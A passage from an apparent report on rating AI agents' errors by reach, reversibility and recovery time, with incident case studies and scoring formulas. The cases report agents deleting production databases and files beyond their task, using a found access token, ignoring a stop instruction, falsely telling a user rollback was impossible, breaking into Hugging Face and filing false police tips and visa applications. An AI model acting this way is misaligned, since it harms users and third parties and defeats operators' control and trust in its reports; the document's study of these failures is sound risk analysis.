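Recent errors need more care, because an error that is two and a half hours old has not yet had 24 hours to recover. Counting it as a failure is too harsh, and leaving it out wastes the information that it has already lasted two and a half hours. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they commonly use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each moment when a recovery happens, it takes the share of the cases still being followed that remain unrecovered, and it multiplies these shares together. With the recent error as an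 eleventh case:

share unrecovered at 24 hours = 9/11 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 ≈ 0.31

The first factor is 9/11 because two of the eleven errors were recovered after an hour. The recent error is included in the first two factors but not the third, so the third has a denominator of 7 instead of 8. An estimated 69% of errors are recovered within a day, compared with 64% if the recent error is counted as unrecovered.

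The method assumes that cases which drop out would have recovered at the same rate as the rest. That is reasonable for a recent error but wrong for the emailed list. If the company closes that case after an hour and removes it from the count, the calculation treats the list's confidentiality as something that will probably return. Irreversible errors, and recoveries that staff have abandoned, have to stay in the denominator permanently.

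A single recovery time can't describe a partial recovery. In case B, nearly all the bookings are back after four hours, some return after three days, and a few are never restored. A company can instead report when it had recovered half of the affected records, when it had recovered 95%, and how many it had given up on.

### Measurements for agents

There is almost no evidence on how long people take to recover from agents' errors. No published dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to track a group of such errors, or of faulty changes in AI-written code, from the mistake to full recovery. The large datasets on incident durations mostly describe ordinary software failures from before companies gave agents much access. AWS treats recovery objectives for each failure scenario as a mark of the fourth of its five maturity levels, but gives no typical recovery times.

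The few durations available from single incidents measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 13 hours reported for Amazon's Kiro agent is the length of a service disruption. The two hours in Meta's case is the time from the exposure of the data to its discovery, which doesn't show when, or whether, the exposure was fully repaired.

The older data is a weak guide to agents' recovery times. An agent's wrong command is often valid and produces no error message, so it could take longer to discover than an ordinary outage, which tends to set off alarms. Agents also act on several systems in one task, which leaves more to reconcile. But software can log every tool call, and a complete log would show engineers exactly what to undo, which is more than they usually know after a person's mistake. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

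Better figures would require companies to record when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, when the agent stopped, when the service returned and when the last affected person had recovered what they lost. Many companies may be unable to record even the first of these times reliably. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from Partnership on AI, finds that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently produce the records needed to monitor them.

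## Recorded agent incidents measured on the three dimensions

Nobody has published a dataset that follows agents' errors through to recovery, so the evidence on real cases comes from individual accounts. The main source is usually the person who lost something, who often wrote the account before knowing what an engineer could still recover. In the best-documented case, the estimate of severity changed completely within three days.

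### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle assignments, so it closely resembles the booking company in cases A to D. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database.

Crane, the founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. When he asked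 the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That fits the events, though a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He blames Railway for offering no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but this one had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Either way, the token could reach far more than its purpose required. The incident affected only one volume, but it was the one that PocketOS's customers depended on.

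On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, which let the firms work again, but with large gaps in their data. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the correction to take weeks. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

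According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News, 2026), Crane announced on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered the deleted data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed that the recovery took his team 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

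| | Estimate on 25 April | Estimate by 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | PocketOS and the rental firms that use it | The same |
| Newest usable copy | Three months old | Recent enough for Railway to say that all the data is back |
| Recovery time | No end in sight, with weeks of billing corrections | About two days |
| Permanent loss | Three months of bookings, apart from what staff could rebuild | No data, but a weekend of disruption and manual work |
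| Closest example | Case C | Case A for the data, but with a wait of two days |

The backups still existed, but the route the agent used to delete the volume made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway keeps both the backups that customers schedule and its own off-site "disaster backups" in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab does not say which kind Railway restored or how old the backup was, so the claim that PocketOS lost nothing from the last hours before the deletion is based on the company's word and Crane's evident relief.

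The restoration took about 1% of the recovery time. Most of the rest passed before anyone confirmed that a usable copy existed. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but in the same post he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. A 30-minute restoration started immediately would have finished before the first rental firm opened on Saturday.

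By Sunday the firms had been working from the three-month-old copy for a day or more, so somebody presumably had to combine the bookings made there with the recovered ones. Neither Crane nor Railway describes this step.

The case also shows that an action's reversibility depends on how the command is issued. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups. If that delay had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the agent's command himself.

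Other customers can't count on the same rescue, and most won't have a post with millions of views behind them, as Crane did. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, a customer who had wiped a live database asked whether Railway held any hidden copies. Railway's support bot replied that the company kept none beyond the backups that customers set up themselves. This seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway maintains disaster backups whether or not a customer has configured any. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to make the same check.

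### Deletions with a copy out of reach

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin, who described the case in a series of posts on X, had told the agent to make no changes at the time. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he later found that it worked.

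The agent's wrong answer could have done more damage than the deletion. A user who believed it would have started rebuilding the records by hand and might have let the saved version expire. An agent's statement that something is permanently lost is a reason to check with the provider at once, but it should not settle the severity rating.

According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up temporary files in February 2026, and it deleted a folder with more than 15,000 family photos spanning 15 years. The agent used a command that bypasses the Trash folder, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped him restore the photos through iCloud, Apple's online storage.

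In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned to a message from Claude, which had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Claude also wrote that it had not restored the files and suggested Dropbox, the online storage service he used, where he recovered them. Unlike Replit's agent, Claude correctly reported the state of the files and suggested the right place to look for a copy.

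A developer's website was recovered less completely in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, retells the developer's Reddit post. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands on its own. The agent gave a database tool the address of the live database instead of the disposable one the tool expected, which it empties before use.

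The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It took about ten minutes, and within minutes the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and data held elsewhere covered most of the loss. Two tables disappeared because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that didn't include them. The developer had to rebuild and refill parts of the site, and the post doesn't give the time this took. This was a personal project, so a similar error at a company with paying customers would have had a much wider reach.

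### Deletions that cost months of work

In September 2026, another developer asked Claude Code to repair copies of a set of programs for analysing stock-options data and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 links to the live folders. The clean-up followed the links and removed about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds.

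The deletion also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git history, which was on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Claude Code has its own undo function, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing the official documentation, notes that it covers changes made with the agent's editing tools and not files deleted by commands. It therefore could not restore the files either. Readers suggested recovery software, but no account reports whether it helped. The case rests on one Reddit post, which its writer has since deleted.

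The most expensive deletion may not have been an agent's error. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed during the day. TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then said that no "independently acting" agent was responsible and that the main problem was a failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI".

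TV4's second statement is consistent with a person misdirecting an AI tool, but its last one rules AI out. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigation or Aftonbladet's sources are right. The dispute affects whether the case counts as an agent error, but not how severe the loss was.

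The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can re-edit the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people will have to help redo it. The premiere moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027, a delay of at least 40 days. In this report's terms, the new edit compensates for the loss without restoring it, because the editors will not make every cut the same way and cannot recover the time they spent on the first version.

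### Errors that deleted nothing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or begin to contain them, until 20 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

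Here the victim knew about the problem at least four days before the operator did. When an agent deletes its operator's data, the missing database alerts the operator. When the agent harms somebody else, the operator needs either good logs or a complaint to find out, and may take time to connect the complaint to its agents. Restoring files is only a small part of repairing an intrusion, because the affected company has to work out what the intruders saw and replace any passwords or keys they could have copied.

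Agents can also err by sending false information. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while carrying out test tasks, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Both cases come from a report Anthropic published in October.

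Anthropic can ask the police to disregard a tip and the State Department to cancel an application. These requests are compensation, and they work well only if they arrive before an official acts on the false information. Nobody has said how many officials read the submissions or how much time they spent on them. The incident may have affected nobody, or, if investigators questioned someone because of the tip, a person with no connection to Anthropic.

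### The cases side by side

The table includes two cases from earlier sections, the disruption at Amazon and the data exposure at Meta. It also includes a case from February 2026 that TechRadar describes. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

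| Case | Time the action took | Actual reach | Recovered | Time to discovery | Recovery time | Permanent remainder | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | One customer's database | The database, by rollback | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | The customer |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown | One service in one region | The service | Unknown | 13 hours | Users' lost time | Unnamed employees; Amazon blames a misconfigured role |
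| Family photos, February 2026 | Unknown | One family, over 15,000 photos | The photos | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | The owner |
| Gmail inbox, February 2026 | Unknown | One person, hundreds of emails | Unknown | While the agent was working | Unknown | Unknown | The owner |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | One company and an unknown number of rental firms | All data, according to Railway | Within 10 minutes | About 2 days | A weekend of disruption and manual work | The founder and Railway |
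| Website database, July 2026 | About 10 minutes | One site, 22 tables | Most data | Minutes | Unknown | Some data, amount unknown | The developer, on Reddit |
| Project files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | One developer, 48,218 files | Nothing reported | Soon after, from the agent | Unknown | Possibly all the files | The developer, in a deleted Reddit post |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Unknown | One season and several hundred staff | Only the raw footage survived | Unknown | Until some time in 2027 | Several hundred days of work | Unnamed sources; TV4 denies that AI was involved |
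| Law syllabus, November 2026 | Less than a lunch break | One professor, a year of notes | The files | After lunch | Unknown | None reported | The professor |
| Meta data exposure | Unknown | Sensitive data, number of people unknown | Not applicable | 2 hours | Unknown | Whatever anyone read | Srikumar and Nguyen |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 3 days | One company's systems | Unknown | By 16 July; operator by 20 July | Unknown | Whatever the agents read | OpenAI and METR |
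| Police tip, July 2026 | Unknown | One police website | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Any time officials spent on it | Anthropic |
| Visa applications, 2026 | Unknown | One government website, 20 applications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Any time officials spent on them | Anthropic |

The recovery column has the most gaps. Only the Amazon and PocketOS cases have a figure, and the television edit has a year. People write about an agent's error on the day it happens, when they know how long the deletion took but cannot know how long the repair will take. Headlines therefore report the nine seconds and the 103 seconds, which are poor measures of severity. PocketOS's nine-second deletion led to two days of disruption, and the developer who lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds may never get them back. Both deletions were too fast for anyone to intervene, so the damage could only have been limited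 before or after them.

The amount of data lost is also a poor guide to how many people an incident affects. The largest loss in the table, 48,218 files, affected one person. PocketOS lost a single volume, which left rental customers waiting at counters.

Data recovery depended mostly on having a copy that the agent could not delete. Railway's backups, Dropbox and iCloud were outside the agent's reach, but the Git history was on the same disk as the files. At Mastiff, the backup system failed. Copies not intended as backups also helped, such as the payment records that Crane used on Saturday. The customer in the Railway forum thread lost all appointments but still had tax receipts, because the tax authority held them.

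Several of the deletions were correct commands run on the wrong target. The PocketOS agent assumed it was working in a test environment, the website agent treated the live database as a disposable one, and the clean-up of the test copy followed links into the live folders. A request to delete the test volume would have seemed reasonable in all three cases, so approval rules help only if the person approving can see what the command will delete.

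Deletions came to light quickly, and the agent often reported them itself. Claude told the website developer, the options-data developer and the law professor about the damage without being asked, which probably saved hours. Abdelwahab describes the opposite tendency, in which an agent keeps going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it. Public reports may underrepresent this second kind of failure, because an agent's admission can be quoted in a news story, while a mistake covered by a plausible repair may go unnoticed.

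### What never reaches the news

A deletion that somebody undoes in five minutes rarely makes the news. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken deletions in a year, of which people reverse 900 within minutes and the other 100 are hard to reverse. If 1% of the first group and half of the second become public, the news will contain 9 easily reversed deletions and 50 that were hard to reverse. A reader would conclude that 85% of mistaken deletions are hard to reverse, when the true figure is 10%. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the list above can't be used to estimate any rate.

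Recoveries also get less attention than losses. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reported three months of PocketOS data as permanently lost, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover its recent data. Both relied on the best information available at the time, but the early version has persisted. Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in April, yet its November article on the syllabus mentioned only the nine-second deletion when it recalled the case. That article's headline also omits the rescue through Dropbox, which appears in the line below. Anyone who compiles severity ratings from news reports should look for follow-up reports and record the date of each estimate.

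The public record probably contains too few leaks and false messages compared with dramatic deletions. An agent that sends a customer list to the wrong address leaves the company's data intact, so the company may never learn of the disclosure, even though it cannot be reversed.

Larger collections have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the PocketOS deletion on its *Railway API* page, and most of its entries depend on somebody having published an account. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security software company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. According to *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a summary by the Russian news site RIAMO, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved real damage, including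 65 deletions. The summary does not explain how the 188 cases relate to the 137. Deletions make up 47% of the 137 damaging cases, but these are only reported cases, and the share among all harmful errors may be very different.

RIAMO also cites Cyera's estimate that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Cyera has a commercial interest in such controls, and the estimate assumes that the approver would have noticed the mistake.

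The list can't be used to compare AI companies either, because there are no figures for how many tasks each company's agents carried out. Claude models were involved in five of the eight cases above in which files, emails or records disappeared, but a model that many programmers use for risky work will appear in more reports than one that few people use that way.

HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* summarises ROGUE-AI, a study by researchers at Texas A&M University. The researchers built 108 offline tests from reported agent incidents, each with a control version without the suspected cause. A program checked the final state of the files and data, so the results did not rely on the agent's own report. The researchers reproduced the original damage in 96 tests (89%), but for some of these they had to use older or weaker models or adjust the test. The five leading models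 they tried repeated the mistakes in at most about 30% of cases.

In 62 of the tests there was no attacker, and the agents fell into ordinary traps such as a live database shared with the test system or a payment in the wrong unit. Among 72 tests with actual damage, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having permission to take major actions without a check or a limit (21). Most of the damage still occurred when the instructions repeated a rule such as "do not change this", which matches Crane's experience with his own written rules.

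The replays give a better idea of how likely a known mistake is to recur under the same conditions. But they start from reported incidents, so they also leave out errors that were quietly reversed. Those errors appear mainly in companies' own records, as restored files, reopened calendars and support requests that an engineer closed within the hour. A company could start by counting these cases to learn how often its agents' errors are reversible.

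## Formulas and rules for combining the dimensions

A company with full records of its agents' errors may still need to combine the dimensions into a single judgement, for instance to decide which of two errors engineers should fix first or whether an agent may act without asking. Regulators and researchers have multiplied scores for the dimensions, added up weighted points and set limits that trigger a response, but each method can make some serious errors look minor.

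### People multiplied by minutes

The simplest combination is user-minutes, the number of people affected multiplied by the minutes each is affected. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, adopted it as a common measure when it extended compulsory outage reporting to wireless and satellite companies. It counts the users an outage potentially affects, so a 30-minute outage that could affect 30,000 people comes to

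30 × 30,000 = 900,000 user-minutes

*47 C.F.R. § 4.9* requires a cable company to notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service.

The table applies the measure to the booking company's four cases, counting each rental firm as one user.

| Case | Calculation | User-minutes |
|---|---|---|
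| A: an engineer undoes the deletion | 200 × 5 | 1,000 |
| B: an engineer restores a six-hour-old backup | 200 × 240 | 48,000 |
| C: staff rebuild the records by hand | 200 × 14,400 | At least 2,880,000 |
| D: the agent emails the list to a stranger | 0 firms lose service | 0 |

The order of A, B and C is sensible. Case C has no upper figure because some records are permanently lost, so the firms that need them never fully recover. If the FCC's threshold applied to booking software, an outage at 200 firms would reach it after 75 hours, and only case C lasts that long.

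Case D scores lower than a five-minute interruption, although it is the only case in which none of the damage can be undone. Counting the minutes during which the list is no longer confidential doesn't fix the measure, because the list never becomes confidential again. A leak of two names would then get the same infinite score as a leak of two million.

Multiplying also treats a short wait for many people as equal to a long wait for one. Case A's 1,000 user-minutes would equal one firm losing its calendar for nearly 17 hours. Most people would consider the 17-hour outage worse, since a firm can get through five minutes without its calendar but may lose a day's business in 17 hours.

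The FCC combines the product with a 30-minute minimum, so a 20-minute outage affecting 10 million users is not reportable under this rule, although it comes to 200 million user-minutes. A separate rule makes an outage of at least 30 minutes reportable, however few user-minutes it involves, if it potentially affects certain facilities that serve 911, the emergency number, or 988, the suicide and crisis line, where one missed call could be fatal.

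### When service comes back gradually

User-minutes assume that everybody loses the whole service at once and gets it back at once. If recovery is gradual, a company can plot the loss against time and measure the area under the curve:

lost service = the sum, over all minutes, of people affected × share of the service each has lost

In case B, the calendars return after 4 hours, but staff spend another 72 hours sorting out disputed bookings. Suppose 20 firms have disputes when the service returns, and the number falls steadily to zero. An average of 10 firms are affected over those 4,320 minutes, which adds 43,200 user-minutes to the original 48,000. This nearly doubles the score, but it counts a firm with one disputed booking as having lost its whole service. If each affected firm is instead counted as having lost a tenth of its service, the addition is 4,320 user-minutes.

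The curve lowers the score in case C. The score of 2,880,000 is based on every firm waiting the full ten days. If staff finish 20 firms at the end of each day, the average wait is 5.5 days and the score falls to 1,584,000, not counting the records that never return. The curve is more accurate than a single multiplication, but it needs a recovery time for each firm, and someone has to judge how much service each has lost. It still gives 0 for case D.

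### Expected harm as a product

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the share of the debt it will not recover and by the amount owed at that point. For an agent, the corresponding formula is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × magnitude × (1 − ψ) × blast radius

where ψ (psi) is the chance of undoing the harm:

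ψ = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the booking company's agent deletes all 200 calendars during a clean-up job, and that a firm loses $500 if its calendar never comes back. The company has a 90% chance of noticing in time and, if it does, an 80% chance that the restoration works. Then ψ is 0.72, and

0.01 × $500 × 0.28 × 200 = $280 per job

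Without a backup, ψ is 0 and the expected harm is $1,000 per job. The formula can also be used to compare remedies. With a backup, halving the chance of the error would reduce the expected harm from $280 to $140, while making the restoration certain to work would reduce it to $100. In this example, rehearsing the restoration would therefore be worth more than making the agent much more careful.

The probability that an agent takes a harmful action grows with the number of steps in the same way as the chance of an irreversible call. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles this probability when the chance per step is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double. With a 0.01% chance per step, the probability is 0.995% over 100 steps and 1.980% over 200.

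Expected harm is a measure of risk, because it includes probability. Without the first factor, the formula gives the severity of the error, here $28,000. This is an average of two outcomes. Either the restoration works and the company loses close to nothing, or it fails and the firms lose $100,000 between them. The average is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of such jobs and can absorb the occasional loss, but it is a poor guide to how much a company with one database could lose.

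Recovery time barely enters the formula. The chance ψ depends on detecting the harm in time, not on how long the repair takes. When everything is recovered, ψ is effectively 1 and the harm is zero, however long recovery took. According to Railway, PocketOS got all its data back, so the formula would not count the weekend that car rental firms spent without their bookings. User-minutes do count the waiting, but they leave out permanent losses.

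This formula captures Case D better than user-minutes do. Nobody can undo the disclosure to the stranger, so ψ is 0 and the full magnitude counts for everyone on the list. Somebody still has to decide how bad each disclosure is. Nagaraj and Lee calculate each kind of harm separately, such as financial loss, exposed data and breaches of rules, instead of converting everything into dollars. They let the company that deploys the agent choose the kinds.

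### Why averages mislead

To apply the product formula, a company might average each factor over its own records and multiply the averages. The result is wrong when the factors rise and fall together. In the example below, half of an agent's errors happen on ordinary days and half during an attack.

| | Share of harm left unrepaired | Customers reached | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
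| During an attack | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Average | 0.5 | 505 | 450.5 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 505 = 252.5, but the true average is 450.5, so a company that used this method would underestimate its harm by 44%. The difference of 198 is the covariance of the two factors, which measures how much they vary together.

Nagaraj and Lee expect this pattern in attacks on agents. An attacker who plants instructions makes a harmful action more likely, and may also delete logs, which delays detection, and gain extra permissions, which widens the reach of the harm. Banks call it wrong-way risk when the amount a borrower owes tends to grow as the borrower's finances get worse.

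In one simulation of a customer-service agent, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The loss at the 99.9th percentile was 210 times the expected loss. The simulation included a common cause by design, so it illustrates how large the error from multiplying averages can be but is not evidence of how large it is for real agents.

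Factors can also move in opposite directions when there is no attacker. An agent that empties 200 calendars will probably set off phone calls within the hour, while one that empties a single quiet firm's calendar may go unnoticed for weeks. If an error that reaches 10 customers leaves 0.9 of the harm unrepaired and one that reaches 1,000 leaves 0.1, the true average is 54.5. Multiplying the average number of customers by the average unrepaired share still gives 252.5, which is more than four times too high. A company therefore can't correct the estimate by adding a fixed margin.

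It is better to calculate the product separately for each situation or recorded error, then average the results. This requires the company to record the factors together for each error, which few companies do. The company can also work backwards from a disaster, which bank supervisors call reverse stress testing. The booking company would start from the permanent loss of all 200 calendars and list what would have to go wrong at once, such as an access token with overly broad permissions, a backup on the same disk and a long weekend with nobody watching. This method avoids relying on an average but doesn't produce a probability.

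### A score for letting an agent act

GuardedAct, the software that tests an agent's proposed repairs on a simulated copy of a cloud service, combines reach and reversibility before the agent acts. Cai and colleagues call the result rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the traffic-weighted blast radius from the simulation. Bmax is the largest B among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The last term, r, is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily people can undo that type of repair. The agent may proceed if RC is at least 0.6; otherwise, a person decides.

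The researchers set the r values from 30 past recoveries that people had labelled by hand. With those values and the 0.6 threshold, a repair passes if its B is no more than 0.4 / (1 − r) of the widest candidate's:

| Type of repair | r | Largest share of Bmax that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Shifting traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% |
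| Draining work from a service | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restarting a service | 0.10 | 44% |

An agent can therefore always restore an earlier configuration without asking, however many services the simulation shows this would disrupt, because that type of repair never scores below 0.90. A repair of any other type always goes to a person if it is the widest candidate, even if its effects would be tiny.

The score also depends on what else the model happened to propose. Suppose a restart has a B of 0.15. If the model also proposes a repair with a B of 0.75, the restart scores

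1 − (0.15 / 0.75) × 0.9 = 0.82

and goes ahead. If the restart is the only proposal, Bmax is 0.15 and it scores

1 − (0.15 / 0.15) × 0.9 = 0.10

so a person has to approve it. Nothing about the restart or its consequences has changed. A model that added one reckless proposal to every list would get most of its other repairs approved automatically.

An operator could avoid this by replacing Bmax with a fixed figure, such as the largest B among its past incidents. If that figure were 3, the restart would score 0.955 in both situations. But if the records included one extreme incident, almost every later repair would look safe.

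Multiplication causes another fault. If B is 0, RC is 1 whatever the value of r, just as a zero factor gives case D no user-minutes. Applied to an agent that sends messages, the formula would therefore give the email in case D full confidence.

### How well GuardedAct's rule worked

Cai and colleagues tested the software on a sample social network made up of many small services. They introduced five faults, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and a wrong setting, and tried each of four repair methods 100 times on every fault. The table compares the four methods. Collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that ran badly after the repair.

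| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules written by people | Model limited to five types of repair | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Failed repairs that the software could roll back | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
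| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair produced more than half of the reduction in collateral damage. The simulation and the approval rule produced the rest, which is still a large gain, but the software had to send 35% of actions to a person to achieve it.

The recovery times almost certainly leave out the time that person needs. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer on average than the model limited to five repairs, and the simulation alone takes 8.2 seconds per action. The remaining 0.6 seconds is too short for an engineer to review a third of the actions. In a real company, the average would depend mostly on how quickly somebody answered, and at night an answer could take far longer than the fault itself.

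The threshold sets the balance between harm and delay. As the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%, harm fell from 12% to under 2%, and the share of trials that recovered fell from 94% to 65%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70.

When Cai and colleagues removed the approval rule, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, to roughly 70%. Yet at a threshold of 0.3, when the rule stops only 5% of actions, recovery was 94%. Letting through that last 5% is unlikely to lower recovery by more than 20 points, and they do not explain the difference. They also do not report whether repairs with a high RC were easier to roll back than those with a low one, which would be the most direct test of the formula. The trials therefore provide stronger evidence for simulating a repair before making it than for this way of combining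 reach and reversibility.

### Weighted points

Adding avoids the problem with zeros. The US government's cybersecurity agency uses a points system for security incidents, and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in April 2017, list the eight things it scores:

- the effect on services
- the type of information lost or exposed
- recoverability
- where in the network the activity took place
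- what the attackers were observed doing
- who they are
- how far other sectors depend on the organisation
- the national impact if its service failed completely

According to the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, the system takes a weighted average:

score = the sum of weight × points for each item, scaled to between 0 and 100

The score places the incident in one of seven priority levels, from "negligible" to "emergency". At the "high" level, CISA suggests that the affected agency declare a major incident, which the agency must then report to Congress within seven days.

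Recoverability has four levels. Recovery is "regular" if its length is predictable with existing resources, "supplemented" if its length is predictable with additional resources, and "extended" if its length is unpredictable and the organisation needs outside help. The last level is "not recoverable", and the guidelines give the example of sensitive data stolen and posted publicly. Case D would probably be at that level, and the lost records in case C might be too. Cases A and B would both be "regular", although one takes five minutes and the other four hours, because the scale measures predictability and resources rather than time.

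A weighted average can rank either of two incidents higher, depending on the weights. The points in this example are hypothetical, and the other five items each score 20 in both incidents.

| Incident | Effect on services | Information | Recoverability | Score with equal weights | Score if services count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list emailed to a stranger | 0 | 60 | 100 | 32.5 | 26 |
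| Booking system down, repair time predictable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40 |

The email is worse with equal weights, but the outage is worse when services get triple weight. The incidents themselves don't determine which weights to use. NCCIC, the US government centre that ran the system, recommends in its *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* that organisations change the options and values to suit their own needs, and describes its example values as notional.

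With equal weights, recoverability can add at most 12.5 points out of 100. An incident that can't be repaired therefore gets a low score if it rates low on the other seven items. The number of people affected is not one of the eight items. CISA asks agencies to report it, but reach affects the score only through the two items on other sectors and national impact, which CISA's own analysts assess.

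Three of the eight items describe the attack, which makes sense for an agency that has to find out who is behind an intrusion. When an AI agent deletes the wrong database, there is no attacker to identify. A company adapting the system to agents' errors would do better to drop those items than to score them all zero, which would lower every total.

### Recovery outside the score

Software companies rate the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10 with a standard called CVSS. Version 4.0 includes a value for recovery, meaning how a system regains its performance and availability after an attack. The options are automatic, by a user, irrecoverable or not defined (Rapid7, 2023).

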